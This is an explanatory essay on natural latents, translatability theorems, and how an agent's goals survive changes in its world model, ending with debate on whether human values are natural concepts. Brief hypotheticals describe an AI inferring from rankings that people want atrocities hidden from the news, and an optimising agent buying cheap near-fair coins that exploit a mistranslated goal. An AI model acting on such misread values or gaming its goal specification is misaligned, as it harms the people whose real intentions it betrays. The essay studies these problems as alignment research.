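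Given $\Lambda$, the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ equals the part that seeing $X_1$ would remove plus the part that would remain, which gives the top line. The bottom line holds because the information $X_1$ gives about $\Lambda'$ is at most the information it gives about $X_2$ plus the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains after seeing $X_2$.

The converse also holds approximately. If Alice's latent has at most $\varepsilon$ bits of entropy given every mediator, then it has at most $\varepsilon$ bits given $X_1$ and at most $\varepsilon$ given $X_2$.

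With more than two observables, the error bound grows with their number. Treating a thousand die rolls as separate observables therefore gives a poor bound, and a single roll reveals very little about the die's bias anyway. Grouping the first 500 rolls into one observable and the last 500 into another solves both problems. Some observables don't need grouping. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives the example of a bucket of water at equilibrium, where a thermometer reads the same in every part.

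### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, meaning whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times and does the same.

The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so $\varepsilon_{\text{med}} = 0$. The median of the first batch is approximately redundant, because Carol can determine it with certainty from the first batch and can nearly always guess it from the second. Wentworth and Lorell calculated the error by averaging Carol's uncertainty about this median over every possible number of heads in the second batch, which gives about 0.058 bits.

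A rough calculation gives almost the same figure. A batch of 1,000 flips measures the bias to within about 0.03, so Carol is in real doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. The probability of that is 0.06, and her uncertainty is then close to a full bit.

The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within $0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12$ bits. Someone who knew nothing about the coin would have one bit of uncertainty about the median. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy terms is zero and the bound can be halved, which Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise.

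These errors are averages over all the coins Carol might have. If her coin is perfectly fair, knowing its bias doesn't help at all in guessing the median. The error in bits can therefore be small even with complete failure in a rare case, which could matter if that case is the important one.

The median is redundant but does not mediate. Two batches with a majority of heads might both have about 90% heads, and the median doesn't capture that. The natural latent, if there is one, should be the bias itself. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* treats a die's bias as natural when stated "to reasonable precision", and this qualification matters because the level of rounding affects both conditions. If Carol rounds the bias very finely, her two batches will often give different rounded values, which weakens redundancy. If she rounds it coarsely, the batches will still share information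 beyond the rounded value, which weakens mediation.

This problem amounts to about half a bit, because a second batch of the same size narrows Carol's estimate of the bias by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and $\log_2 \sqrt{2} = 1/2$. Larger batches don't remove this half bit, but they make it smaller relative to the information the batches share. Two batches of 1,000 flips share nearly four bits. Two chunks of gas with $10^{26}$ molecules each share something like forty, because each chunk determines the temperature to about one part in $10^{13}$. So the bias of Carol's coin is only roughly a natural latent, and temperature comes much closer.

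### The Telephone Theorem and its critics

Wentworth's earlier mathematics had no error bounds of this kind. The *Telephone Theorem*, named after the children's game of whispering a message down a line, is about a chain of variables $M_1 \to M_2 \to \dots$ in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. Let $f_n(M_n) = P(M_1 \mid M_n)$, which is everything that someone who sees $M_n$ can infer about $M_1$. The theorem is that in the limit of large $n$,

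$$f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

Any information that survives across a long chain is therefore carried by some quantity that stays the same from one link to the next. The total energy of the gas in a closed box is one example. The theorem was an attempt to make precise the idea in *Alignment By Default* that only a summary of a tree matters far from it.

A later version did not use the chain. It starts with a system of many parts and redraws them one at a time, each at random from its distribution given all the others, for a long time. Redrawing a part erases any information that only that part contained, but information contained in many parts tends to survive. This redundant information was the new candidate for what abstractions are made of.

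In 2023, the AI safety researchers Chan, Lang and Jenner examined these results and found them weaker than many readers supposed. The Telephone Theorem puts no limit on the size of the summary, though people often cited it as a reason to expect small ones. It holds even for chains that preserve every detail of $M_1$ forever. The equality only has to hold in the limit, so it can fail at every finite step, and people use abstractions at finite distances. Redundancy has a similar problem, since in a system that contains exactly two copies of every variable, all of the information is redundant but none of it summarizes anything.

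Wentworth agreed with much of this, including the point about finite distances. Wentworth had expected, based on physics, that little information would survive, but conceded that this was arguably not true in general.

The 2025 theorems address the complaint about infinite limits, since they apply to two observables of any size and have explicit error bounds. However, they don't guarantee that natural latents are small. If the two observables are exact copies of each other, the natural latent is a complete copy too, so a translator could recover everything even though nothing had been abstracted.

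### Latents that the observables do not quite determine

Earlier versions of natural latents used a looser redundancy condition. Under that condition, someone who has seen one observable learns nothing more about the latent by seeing the other, but may still be uncertain about it. Wentworth and Lorell call such latents *stochastic*, and they call a latent *deterministic* if each observable determines it.

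A reader of their work suggested an everyday example. Suppose a mirror fogs up and a person gets goose pimples below about the same temperature. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing about the mirror from the person's skin. Someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the skin, but still doesn't know the temperature. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent. The deterministic one is whether it is cold enough for the mirror to fog, which either observable reveals.

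Stochastic latents are more common, but they can contain random noise unrelated to the observables, so guarantees about them need awkward qualifications. In the forum version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell call an earlier paper based on stochastic latents mediocre for this reason. They wanted to show that requiring latents to be deterministic loses no generality, because a good deterministic latent exists wherever a good stochastic one does. In August 2025 they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

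Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a fatal flaw in the proof after spending about 20 hours trying to improve its bounds, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). One step was supposed to increase the error by at most a small factor, but they found cases in which the increase had no limit. They still believed the conclusion. In extensive computer searches over small examples, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

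Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026, after about a month of work with language models, and checked the proof with the program Lean. For any two finite observables, there is a function $g$ of them such that, for every latent $\Lambda$,

$$\begin{aligned} &H(g \mid X_1) + H(g \mid X_2) + I(X_1; X_2 \mid g) \\ &\quad \le C \,\big[\, I(\Lambda; X_2 \mid X_1) + I(\Lambda; X_1 \mid X_2) + I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) \,\big] \end{aligned}$$

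Lorell's value for $C$ was 1,771. Others soon lowered it to 96, proved that it cannot be lower than 1.948, and extended the result to any number of observables.

The translatability theorem does not depend on this result, but the result affects how widely the theorem applies. With $C = 96$, if a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, there must be a deterministic latent with an error of at most about 0.1 bits, which is a useful guarantee. The guarantee is empty for Carol's coin, because the bias has a total stochastic error of about one bit, half a bit for each batch, and the resulting bound of about 96 bits is far more than the information the batches share. If the true constant is close to 2, as the searches suggest, the result will cover many more cases.

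### Conditions that may fail

Many pairs of observables have no good natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined from each observable separately and the observables are independent given that quantity. For example, if two strings of bits begin with the same hundred random bits and then continue independently, those hundred bits are the natural latent. If each observable is instead a single flip of Carol's coin, the bias still mediates between the flips, but one flip reveals far too little about it.

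A low error doesn't prove that an interesting latent exists either. Harwood and Gillen point out that a constant satisfies redundancy perfectly, and that its mediation error is the amount of information the observables share. When two observables are almost independent, a constant is therefore an almost perfect natural latent. Experimenters who report a small error should compare it with the amount of shared information.

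Alice and Bob also have to divide the world in the same way. Suppose two boxes each contain a red card and a blue card. The two red cards share a number, the two blue cards share a number, and these numbers are unrelated. If Alice compares one box with the other, she will find a natural latent consisting of both numbers, but if Bob compares the red cards with the blue cards, he will find nothing in common.

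Chan, Lang and Jenner had raised this objection to the earlier theory. Wentworth replied that the universe has a strongly preferred division, because things interact locally. He argued that no sensible agent would define a variable by mixing together the states of five distant patches of space, and that different ways of describing a single patch make no difference to the mathematics. The critics were doubtful, because physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, which seems reasonable but mixes all the particles together.

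Locality seems to be a good answer for rooms, gases and trees. It is less clear what the local parts would be for concepts like debts and promises.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem only establishes that a function exists, and that function might be very hard to find or compute. For example, Bob could store the temperature in a scrambled code, and his latent would still determine Alice's. Critics objected that the theory did not explain how minds encode their abstractions. Wentworth agreed completely and added that this had become the main topic of the work. A related task remains for the agents in the 2025 paper, who "still need to do the hard work" of finding out which words refer to which latents.

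### From translatable to used

The translatability theorem doesn't establish the natural abstraction hypothesis that many kinds of mind will use the same concepts. Bob can satisfy every assumption of the theorem by using a whole chunk of gas as his latent, without having anything like a concept of temperature.

Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal arguments that certain systems should tend to learn natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that must predict one thing from another through a narrow channel should tend to store that latent and little else. It is also the largest redundant latent, so a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track it. They present both arguments as intuitions and note that convergence was not the main subject of their paper.

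The argument about narrow channels is plausible and fits the fact that real minds have limited memory. But it does less to explain which natural latents a mind will learn. The world contains countless pairs of observables, and many may have a natural latent that is of no use to anyone.

Another researcher who reviewed the debate thought that the theory should engage much more with the mathematics of learning. A claim about which abstractions all minds learn ought to take account of which ones a learner can find, with how much data and how much computation. This seems to me — the

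 theorems start from two agents who have already learned the same predictions — the most serious gap in the case for convergence. A concept could be natural and yet take more data or computing power to discover than any real mind has.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also worried about the lack of experiments, nearly two years after Wentworth had announced a project to test the hypothesis. Wentworth had tried a few but hadn't written them up. An attempt to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, basically failed, but a similar attempt on a network that generates images went quite well. Wentworth thought that experiments were for finding the right theory, and that polished ones could wait until it existed.

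### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different approach. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk then has to fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that clerks carry as little text as possible. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need differential equations, it helps to put those in a separate notebook with both tags.

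*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin decides whether three words will be about animals or tools, and each word is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Storing each word separately takes two bits per word, so answering a question about two of the words requires reading four bits. But the two words contain only three bits of information, because they share a topic. Storing the topic once, with a tag for all three words, reduces this to three. The topic is also an exact natural latent, since any one of the words reveals it and the words are independent given the topic.

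Eisenstat proved that any two sufficiently efficient ways of organising the same data must approximately correspond. Unlike the theorem about natural latents, this one covers a whole system of concepts at different levels, and later work has shown that agreement between natural latents is a special case of it. Its conditions are demanding, and Demski notes that some data cannot meet them even approximately, and that the theory does not account for how much computation is required. It also provides no algorithm for finding efficient ways to organise data. Kirchner used the theory's scoring rule to compare ways of extracting concepts from small networks, but did not test whether two good sets of concepts agree.

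Eisenstat (2026), in *Research Directions in Condensation*, describes a case in which two agents' concepts should correspond only loosely. A random walk moves one step up or down at each moment. One agent might summarise it by its height at the halfway point, then at the quarter points, and so on, while another might start with its height a third of the way along. Both descriptions work because the height at any moment mediates between the path before it and the path after it. But the agents have chosen different moments, so their concepts don't match one to one. Eisenstat expects that a few of one agent's variables would approximately determine each of the other's. The agents could then translate for each other fairly well, though each would need several of its own concepts to express one of the other's.

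## What the translation theorems imply for goals

To carry its goal into a new world model, an agent needs to translate only the variables that its utility function uses. The heating agent could lose its concepts of draughts and radiators in an ontology shift and still know what to aim for, as long as it could work out the temperature.

Wentworth and Lorell state their theorems for latents in general and do not apply them to utility functions. The argument about goals below, including the error rates for Carol's coin, extends their results and does not appear in their paper.

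### What a goal variable has to satisfy

Let $G$ be the variable that the agent cares about, so its utility is $U(G)$. Suppose $G$ is redundant over two observables, which means that the agent could read it off either one: $G = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. The agent then adopts a new model that makes the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but explains them by a different latent $\Lambda$, which mediates between them. Since a mediator determines every redundant latent, there is a function $g$ with

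$$G = g(\Lambda), \qquad U_{\text{new}}(\Lambda) = U(g(\Lambda))$$

This $g$ serves as de Blanc's map. The agent can compute it for a given value of $\Lambda$ by applying $f_1$ to any state of $X_1$ that is possible under that value, since every such state gives the same answer. For example, if $\Lambda$ consists of the energy, volume and number of molecules of a gas, the agent can imagine any chunk of such a gas and work out its temperature.

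The converse carries over too: if $G$ is certain to survive whatever mediator the new model uses, it must be redundant.

The goal variable itself does not have to mediate. Suppose an agent only wants a gas to stay above freezing. Knowing that the gas is above freezing leaves most of the correlation between two chunks unexplained, but any mediator still determines whether it is above freezing. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's paper applied the same reasoning to a machine and a person. If the machine's latent mediates and the person cares about something redundant, the person can in principle work it out from the machine's latent without seeing the observables. The commenter added that people often care about things that typical sensors do not come close to determining.

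Without mediation, however, a constant passes the test, as another commenter noticed. A constant goal gives every outcome the same score, so it survives every ontology shift because it contains no preferences that could be lost.

The condition restricts which variable the agent cares about, but not which values of that variable it prefers. An agent that wants $G$ as high as possible meets the condition if and only if an agent that wants $G$ as low as possible does.

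The theorem lets the agent plan with the latents alone. Since $X_1$ is part of both models, the agent could instead skip the translation and keep applying $f_1$ to $X_1$. But it would then have to predict the detailed state of an observable, possibly every molecule in one corner of the room, whenever it evaluated a plan.

### Noise

Exact redundancy is rare. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives an example in which Alice sees a random bit and Bob sees a copy of it, except that one time in a hundred a fresh random bit replaces the copy. They share 0.955 bits of information, but there is no informative variable that both can determine with certainty. Such a variable would have to be both a function $f_1$ of Alice's bit and a function $f_2$ of Bob's. Alice can see a 0 when Bob sees either a 0 or a 1, so $f_1(0)$ must equal both $f_2(0)$ and $f_2(1)$. The same is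 true of $f_1(1)$, so all four values are equal and the variable is a constant.

In a world with this kind of noise, only the agent with no preferences has an exact guarantee, and every other agent must rely on the approximate theorem. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates how small the mediation and redundancy errors can be together when the observables are two noisy, normally distributed measurements. Even if the measurements are nearly identical, the larger error can't fall below about a fifth of a bit.

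A goal variable can get below this floor because it does not have to mediate. The median of Carol's coin does so, with a redundancy error of 0.058 bits. Coarse goals, such as wanting a coin to land mostly heads, are generally easier to carry over than fine ones, such as wanting its bias to be 0.7314.

### A translated goal for the coin

Suppose Carol builds an agent that gets one point for every coin that lands mostly heads in 1,000 flips. In the agent's first model, every coin is either a heads coin or a tails coin. Later it learns that each coin has a bias, a probability of heads anywhere between 0 and 1. The obvious translation of its goal gives the agent one point for each coin with a bias above one half.

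For someone who knows the bias, the uncertainty about the majority is at most 0.12 bits, or 0.058 in the tighter version. A standard inequality turns bits into a chance of error. Someone who always guesses the most probable value of $G$ is wrong with probability

$$P(\text{error}) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2} H(G \mid \Lambda)$$

So the old and new scores differ for at most about 6% of coins, or 3% with the tighter limit.

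If $\Lambda$ mediates exactly, goals also have a more direct bound. The chance of error is at most the chance that the two observables give different readings of $G$, because the readings are independent given $\Lambda$ and so can't match more often than the most probable reading occurs. Two batches from a random coin have different majorities about 1.8% of the time. The true error rate is lower, about 1.3%, because a batch's majority is likely to be misleading only when the coin's bias is very close to one half.

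All these figures are for an all-or-nothing score, where each error loses the agent a whole point. If the score were the fraction of heads instead, the agent could replace that fraction with the bias and lose very little, since the two typically differ by less than 0.02 in 1,000 flips.

### When the agent chooses the coins

The error rate of 1.3% is an average over coins with every possible bias, but an agent with a goal does not pick its coins at random. Suppose coins that favour heads more strongly cost more. The agent will buy the cheapest coins that earn a point under its translated goal, perhaps with a bias of 0.501. Only about half of these coins earn a point under the original goal, because a coin this close to fair lands mostly tails almost as often as mostly heads. The same translation now has an error rate of about 50%.

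The general rule is simple. If the average error rate is $\delta$, and the agent steers into situations that used to make up a fraction $q$ of all cases, then

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{those situations}) \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{q}$$

An agent that picks the best of a thousand options may be selecting a region with $q = 0.001$. An average error rate of one in a thousand then guarantees nothing there, since all the errors could fall in that region. An agent that optimises strongly therefore needs a much more accurate translation than one that mostly leaves the world as it is.

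Carol's agent could avoid the problem if it scored each coin by the probability that a batch will be mostly heads. A coin with a bias of 0.501 would then earn about half a point, and better coins might be worth their price. This is the right solution if the goal was always about the flips. But perhaps Carol wanted coins that favour heads and used a batch of flips as a test, in which case it is better to read the goal as being about the bias. In the old model, the agent had no reason to distinguish these two goals.

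An agent's actions can also break the redundancy. In a closed room at equilibrium, the state of either corner is enough to predict what a thermometer on the wall will show. The thermometer reading is therefore redundant too, and the theorem carries it into the new model just as it does the temperature. If the agent then holds a match under the thermometer, the reading no longer matches the room's temperature. If it runs a heater in one corner and an air conditioner in the other, even the corners differ in temperature, and $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ become separate goals.

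A stronger condition would catch some of these cases. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* shows that if a latent remains natural in a weighted mixture of models when the weights change, it is approximately natural in each model. In one illustration, an investor averages several models of share prices and finds a latent that represents market conditions. One of the models is a random number generator. If the investor gives that model more weight, the latent is no longer natural.

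The same test would expose the weakness in the coin agent's goal. As nearly fair coins get more weight, the two batches more often indicate different majorities, and the goal variable is no longer close to redundant. A designer could run such tests before letting an agent choose its own coins, but only for the kinds of coin the designer had thought of.

### Corrections

As stated, the translatability theorem doesn't cover corrections, but a goal needs less than full agreement about the observables. Agreement matters here only because it ensures that a variable that was redundant in the old model is still redundant in the new one. Suppose the heating agent discovers that its heater is weaker than it believed. It now expects both corners of the room to be colder, but it still expects them to have the same temperature. So $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ still match in the new model, and any mediator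 in that model determines the goal variable. (Wentworth and Lorell don't draw this conclusion, but their proof that mediators determine redundant latents uses only one probability distribution, which can be the new one.)

Small corrections are therefore fairly harmless. If a correction changes no event's probability by more than one percentage point, the chance of a mismatch between the two readings rises by at most one point, and so does the direct bound on the error rate.

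A large correction can leave the goal variable without a counterpart. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output is an exact copy of the input, and she assigns a probability of about $2^{-50}$ to the two being unrelated. Bob's probabilities are reversed. Alice's natural latent is the million-bit message and Bob's is empty, yet about 50 bits of evidence are enough to turn Alice's view into Bob's.

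Suppose Alice has a goal about the message. After seeing that evidence, she believes one message went in and an unrelated one came out, and her goal doesn't determine which one she cared about.

Readers disputed whether this is a flaw in the theory. One compared it to a short paper that reports a decisive experiment between two theories of the brain. The paper contains far less information than a brain, but it could rightly cause researchers to reorganise their concepts. Another reader thought a realistic agent would keep two hypotheses about the channel, each with its own concepts, and weigh them against each other. Alice and Bob expect very different things to happen, and 50 bits is small only compared with a million, so it is reasonable for their concepts to differ. This defends the theory as an account of concepts, but it doesn't help Alice with her goal.

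The post also offers a partial repair, which is to build a latent for each agent by randomly redrawing each part of the system given the rest. The agents still disagree about which values of these latents are likely, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the channel. The post gives a general bound that weakens as the number of variables grows.

A version of the translatability theorem that tolerated small differences in predictions would be valuable. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's paper observed that it would cover a superintelligent machine in any domain where the machine's predictions were not much better than ours. Wentworth agreed, but replied that the theorems are not always robust to such differences.

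### Water and H₂O

People would like to say that "water" meant the same thing before and after chemists discovered that water is H₂O. The theorem supports this only if the discovery did not change the relevant predictions. One commenter, daniel c, thinks the discovery "obviously breaks predictive agreement" and that a final theory of abstraction will need a weaker notion of when two concepts are equivalent.

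The 2025 paper provides the basis for a reply, because the two agents have to agree only about some pair of observables. If the observables are the look, taste and freezing point of two cups of water from the same well, a modern chemist and a villager from 1700 could make much the same predictions about them. They would disagree if the observables included what happens when an electric current passes through each cup, because the chemist expects the current to split the water into hydrogen and oxygen, which nobody expected in 1700.

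The dispute is largely about which observables to use, and a goal can help settle that. For example, someone who wants to keep a garden watered needs only the everyday properties.

Both daniel c and Wentworth describe another version of the theory as more robust. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* replaces probabilities with the lengths of computer programs. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised reasoner that favours the shortest programs that reproduce its data. In the story, one inductor enters a foreign bar, points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". The bartender, also an inductor, serves the right kind of drink, although the two have exchanged far too little information to teach each other their categories.

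This version uses description lengths instead of probabilities, so the agents have no probabilities to disagree about. A latent mediates if a nearly shortest description of all the drinks can consist of the latent plus further details about each drink. It is redundant if a nearly shortest description of each drink separately can begin with it. If one latent mediates and another is redundant, a short program can compute the redundant one from the mediator.

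A reader objected that the argument still assumes agreement in another form, since both inductors observe the same drinks. The post does assume this, along with both inductors dividing the scene into the same individual drinks, and calls it the most egregious simplification of the problem.

The objection is weaker for a single agent that revises its own model, because its old records are the same before and after. But the theorem requires the old latent to come from a nearly shortest description of those records. An agent often corrects its model because the old one described the data badly, and then this theorem doesn't apply either. A real agent also can't be sure it has found the shortest program, because no algorithm can do so in general.

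### New possibilities

Expansion is a separate difficulty because the equation $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ covers only states that the old model treated as possible. The agent can therefore extend $f_1$ to new states in many ways without contradicting its old beliefs.

Suppose Carol's agent discovers thick coins that sometimes land on their edge. One of them gives 400 heads, 300 tails and 300 edges. Heads outnumber tails, but most of the flips are not heads. For ordinary coins, "more heads than tails" and "more than half heads" are equivalent. Both conditions have good translations into a model of thick coins, and the agent has to choose between them.

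*How toy models of ontology changes can be misleading* considers a puzzle much like the one about diamonds made of carbon-14, and says it has no answer partly because the example includes so little context. An agent that makes diamonds for a wedding ring, or to earn money for a company, can use that larger goal to decide whether the new kind of carbon will do. Similarly, if Carol wants the coin to land heads because she bets on heads, the rules of the bet determine what landing on its edge is worth.

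Some new objects cause no trouble. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* uses redness as an example when discussing latents that survive changes of weights. Someone who has found what red cars and red ink have in common can apply the same latent to a new kind of colour experience without working it out again. This helps when the new thing has the old property to some degree, but not with the coin that lands on its edge, because there the old property itself has split in two.

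### Whether the agent will use the translation

Even in a pure refinement, the theorem establishes only that $g$ exists. The heating agent could know $g$ and still stop caring about heat.

The *correspondence principle* gives an agent one reason to keep its goals translatable. In physics, the principle is that new theories should reproduce the successes of old ones. *Extension & Universality* (2015) had already proposed the same requirement for learning agents. A new concept should extend what an agent knows without invalidating it, just as the physics of very large and very small things leaves classical mechanics intact in between. The essay linked this to goals through a best map between ontologies, of the kind de Blanc used.

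The principle in Wentworth's *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* (2025) is that an agent is better off building both its world model and its goals on representations that will keep working as it learns more.

An agent that is still deciding how to represent its goal has a good reason to choose a variable that can be read off either of two separate parts of the world, because such a goal is more durable. This reason has less force for an agent that already has a goal about something non-redundant, such as the reading of one particular sensor, because switching to a more durable goal would mean giving up what it currently wants. Human designers are in a better position to use the principle. They can compare several ways of stating a goal and prefer one that uses a redundant variable, even if they don't know what the next theory of physics will be. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists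 could use natural latents in this way to check whether their work is likely to carry over into future paradigms.

Wentworth uses the term *ontological foundation* for any account of why agents favour some concepts over others, such as why a water bottle seems like a thing and its left half does not. Two of these foundations, the correspondence principle and the need for a common language, are motives for seeking guarantees of translation. Wentworth lists two others, and both bear on whether an agent will have the concept its goal needs.

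One is the structure of the environment, which the Telephone Theorem was meant to capture. That structure is the reason to expect that the heating agent would keep computing temperature even if it had no goal about temperature.

The other is the structure of minds. A neural network's parts pass information to one another through internal interfaces. Wentworth conjectures, while warning that this may be false, that the vast majority of networks that perform a task well use interfaces for which a certain entropy-like quantity is close to its minimum. Networks trained in different ways for the same task would then end up with the same interfaces. A goal that refers to what passes through such an interface might still have something to refer to after retraining. A commenter was less hopeful, because people combine their concepts differently in different contexts, and a fixed interface in a network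 may not correspond to anything so flexible.

Wentworth would ideally develop all three foundations and find that they pick out the same concepts. So far, only the guarantee of translation has a theorem about two agents who use different latents. In the discussion of the 2025 paper, Wentworth also cautioned that anyone trying to apply the work directly to large language models is probably deeply confused.

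Another commenter proposed adding *understandability* to the list. Two programs can do exactly the same thing even if one is full of duplicated code and hard to follow while the other is easy to follow. The commenter considers a guarantee that a translation exists much weaker than a guarantee that it is efficient. An agent that compares thousands of plans has to evaluate $g$ for each one. If that takes too long, it will need a faster stand-in for its goal, and the theorem guarantees nothing about how the stand-in behaves.

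## Whether human values are stated in natural concepts

Temperature is an easy thing to state a goal about. A thermometer in any corner of a room can measure it, and nobody's moral opinions affect what counts as 20 °C. People also want friendship, fairness and good lives for their children, but it is less clear that other minds would have concepts for these.

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth argued that a machine trained only to predict the world would probably end up with a simple representation of human values. He starts by imagining a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation could predict anything they would ever do, so it contains all the information about their values. But an engineer who wanted a machine to pursue those values would also need to know which features of the molecular motion are the values. Wentworth calls this missing information the *embedding*.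 On this view, any sufficiently good predictor contains human values, and the hard part is identifying where they are in it.

Trees pose the same problem, but real networks often represent them simply. Wentworth took this as a sign that "tree" is a natural abstraction. The rest of the argument extends this explanation to values.

Wentworth argued that values could be natural concepts even though they are a jumble of rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce, since trees are an evolved jumble too. The concept "human" summarises what observing one person reveals about distant people, just as "tree" does for trees. Humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, so a predictor with the concept of a human should represent human values as a fairly separate part of that concept. Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems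 would end up with a simple embedding of human values. Wentworth's largest source of doubt was how to think about properties of natural abstractions, as opposed to the abstractions themselves.

That doubt seems justified. Anyone can see how a tree branches, but we have to infer people's values from what they do and say, which also depends on their beliefs, habits and mistakes.

### What values are about

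Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) models a person as an agent whose utility $u(Z)$ depends on latent variables $Z$ in their world model, such as how happy other people are. The person can only act on an estimate of $u(Z)$, but they want $u(Z)$ itself to be high. For example, someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, although they will never find out. A forged letter from the friend would raise the person's estimate of $u(Z)$ without giving them what they want.

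An AI that learns from people's judgements can easily confuse what they value with what they observe. Suppose it shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. Another world's pictures include news photographs of mass graves, and the person ranks it low. The AI could conclude that people mainly want mass killings kept out of the news. It could ask people to rank its possible actions instead, but they can't foresee all the consequences, and some actions may not fit into their world model at all, just as a plan for genetic engineering would not have fit into a medieval judge's.

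Watching what people do doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose someone's utility is

$$u = u_1(Z_1) + w\,u_2(Z_2)$$

where $Z_1$ covers things they can affect and $Z_2$ is the happiness of people whose lives they will never influence. The second term is the same whatever they do, so they would make the same choices for every value of $w$. Their behavior can't reveal whether they care about those people.

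A more basic difficulty is that $Z$ belongs to the person's own world model. Someone might value the happiness of ghosts, which do not exist. They want the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. An AI that plans with this person's model will make bad predictions, but one that plans with a better model may have no input for $u$. This is the rebinding problem, except that one model belongs to the person and the other to the AI.

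Some latents correspond to something outside the mind. Wentworth points out that an alien with a radically different world model could still notice the tree pattern recurring all over the Earth, and realise that examining one tree gives information about others. The natural abstraction hypothesis would explain how people can value things in the world while describing them in concepts that exist only in their heads, because the things they value would be patterns that other minds can find too.

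### Inputs to values and values themselves

This explanation is about $Z$ and does not determine $u$. Two people can have the same concepts of liberty and safety and still disagree about how much liberty to give up for safety. They could hardly disagree about this without shared concepts.

Wentworth later said that *Alignment By Default* had communicated this distinction poorly. The 70% was the probability that both the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and the inputs to human values are natural abstractions. Wentworth later raised the figure to at least 85%, but remained agnostic about whether human values are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because values can differ widely between cultures. Wentworth thought niceness and cooperation were more likely to be natural abstractions than human values as a whole, though perhaps only in an environment made up mostly of human minds.

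Whether a concept is natural can also depend on what one has encountered. Most civilisations would probably have a concept of a sphere. Few would think of the exact shape of a human body unless they met people, and then they would find the concept useful. Human values are probably more like the body shape. A machine that deals with people has good reason to model what they value, but it would be a mistake to expect a machine to arrive at human values by studying stars and molecules.

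A machine that models people might represent values that they struggle to put into words. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* compared this to predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem, which is easier if you know the right answer, or at least the range of acceptable ones. Another commenter doubted that human values have any such answer, because what people say they want and what they would want on reflection may each be inconsistent.

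### Boundaries that depend on what people care about

Yudkowsky gave a reason for pessimism much earlier, in *Unnatural Categories* (2008). He argued that most things people value for their own sake are unnatural categories, meaning categories whose boundaries depend sensitively on the exact values of whoever draws them. For example, one poison might destroy a kidney, while another destroys most of the brain but leaves enough of it to keep the body breathing. Most people would call only the second one fatal. Both destroy an organ, and predicting their effects doesn't require a sharp line between them. People draw the line there because they care far more about brains than about kidneys.

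Arbital's *Value-laden* explains the difficulty of specifying human values in terms of description length. Suppose an AI is supposed to cure cancer without important side effects. A 5% rise in a thyroid hormone probably doesn't matter, but a 5% rise in serotonin that changes the patient's emotional state matters a lot. An AI could have excellent concepts of both chemicals and still need a very long message, written in those concepts, to specify which changes are important. People don't notice the length because their values are already built in. Specifying *any* side effect might be easier, just as describing a library of every possible book takes less information than describing one particular book.

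But a machine that predicts people must also predict what they will call fatal or important, so it has a reason to learn these boundaries as facts about people. Yudkowsky has since left some room for this. In a 2024 comment on Wentworth's essay, he expected an AI's concepts to match human ones to a noticeable degree where they are purely predictive, as with electrons. He expected a worse match for concepts about possible actions, and the worst for *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example was "easy to understand". An AI with no equivalent of effort might sort problems by which of seven methods solves them, and have no general notion of easiness. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective.

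Wentworth replied about a year and a half later that "easy for a human to understand" might still be a natural concept for anything that predicts humans, though nobody should expect an AI to use it in its own thinking the way people do. Wentworth also wanted to use a strong AI first for science and engineering, which need few reflective concepts. The disagreement matters a great deal to both Wentworth and Yudkowsky. In the essay, Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about alien concepts at 10–20%, and accepts that a 99% chance of catastrophe would then be reasonable.

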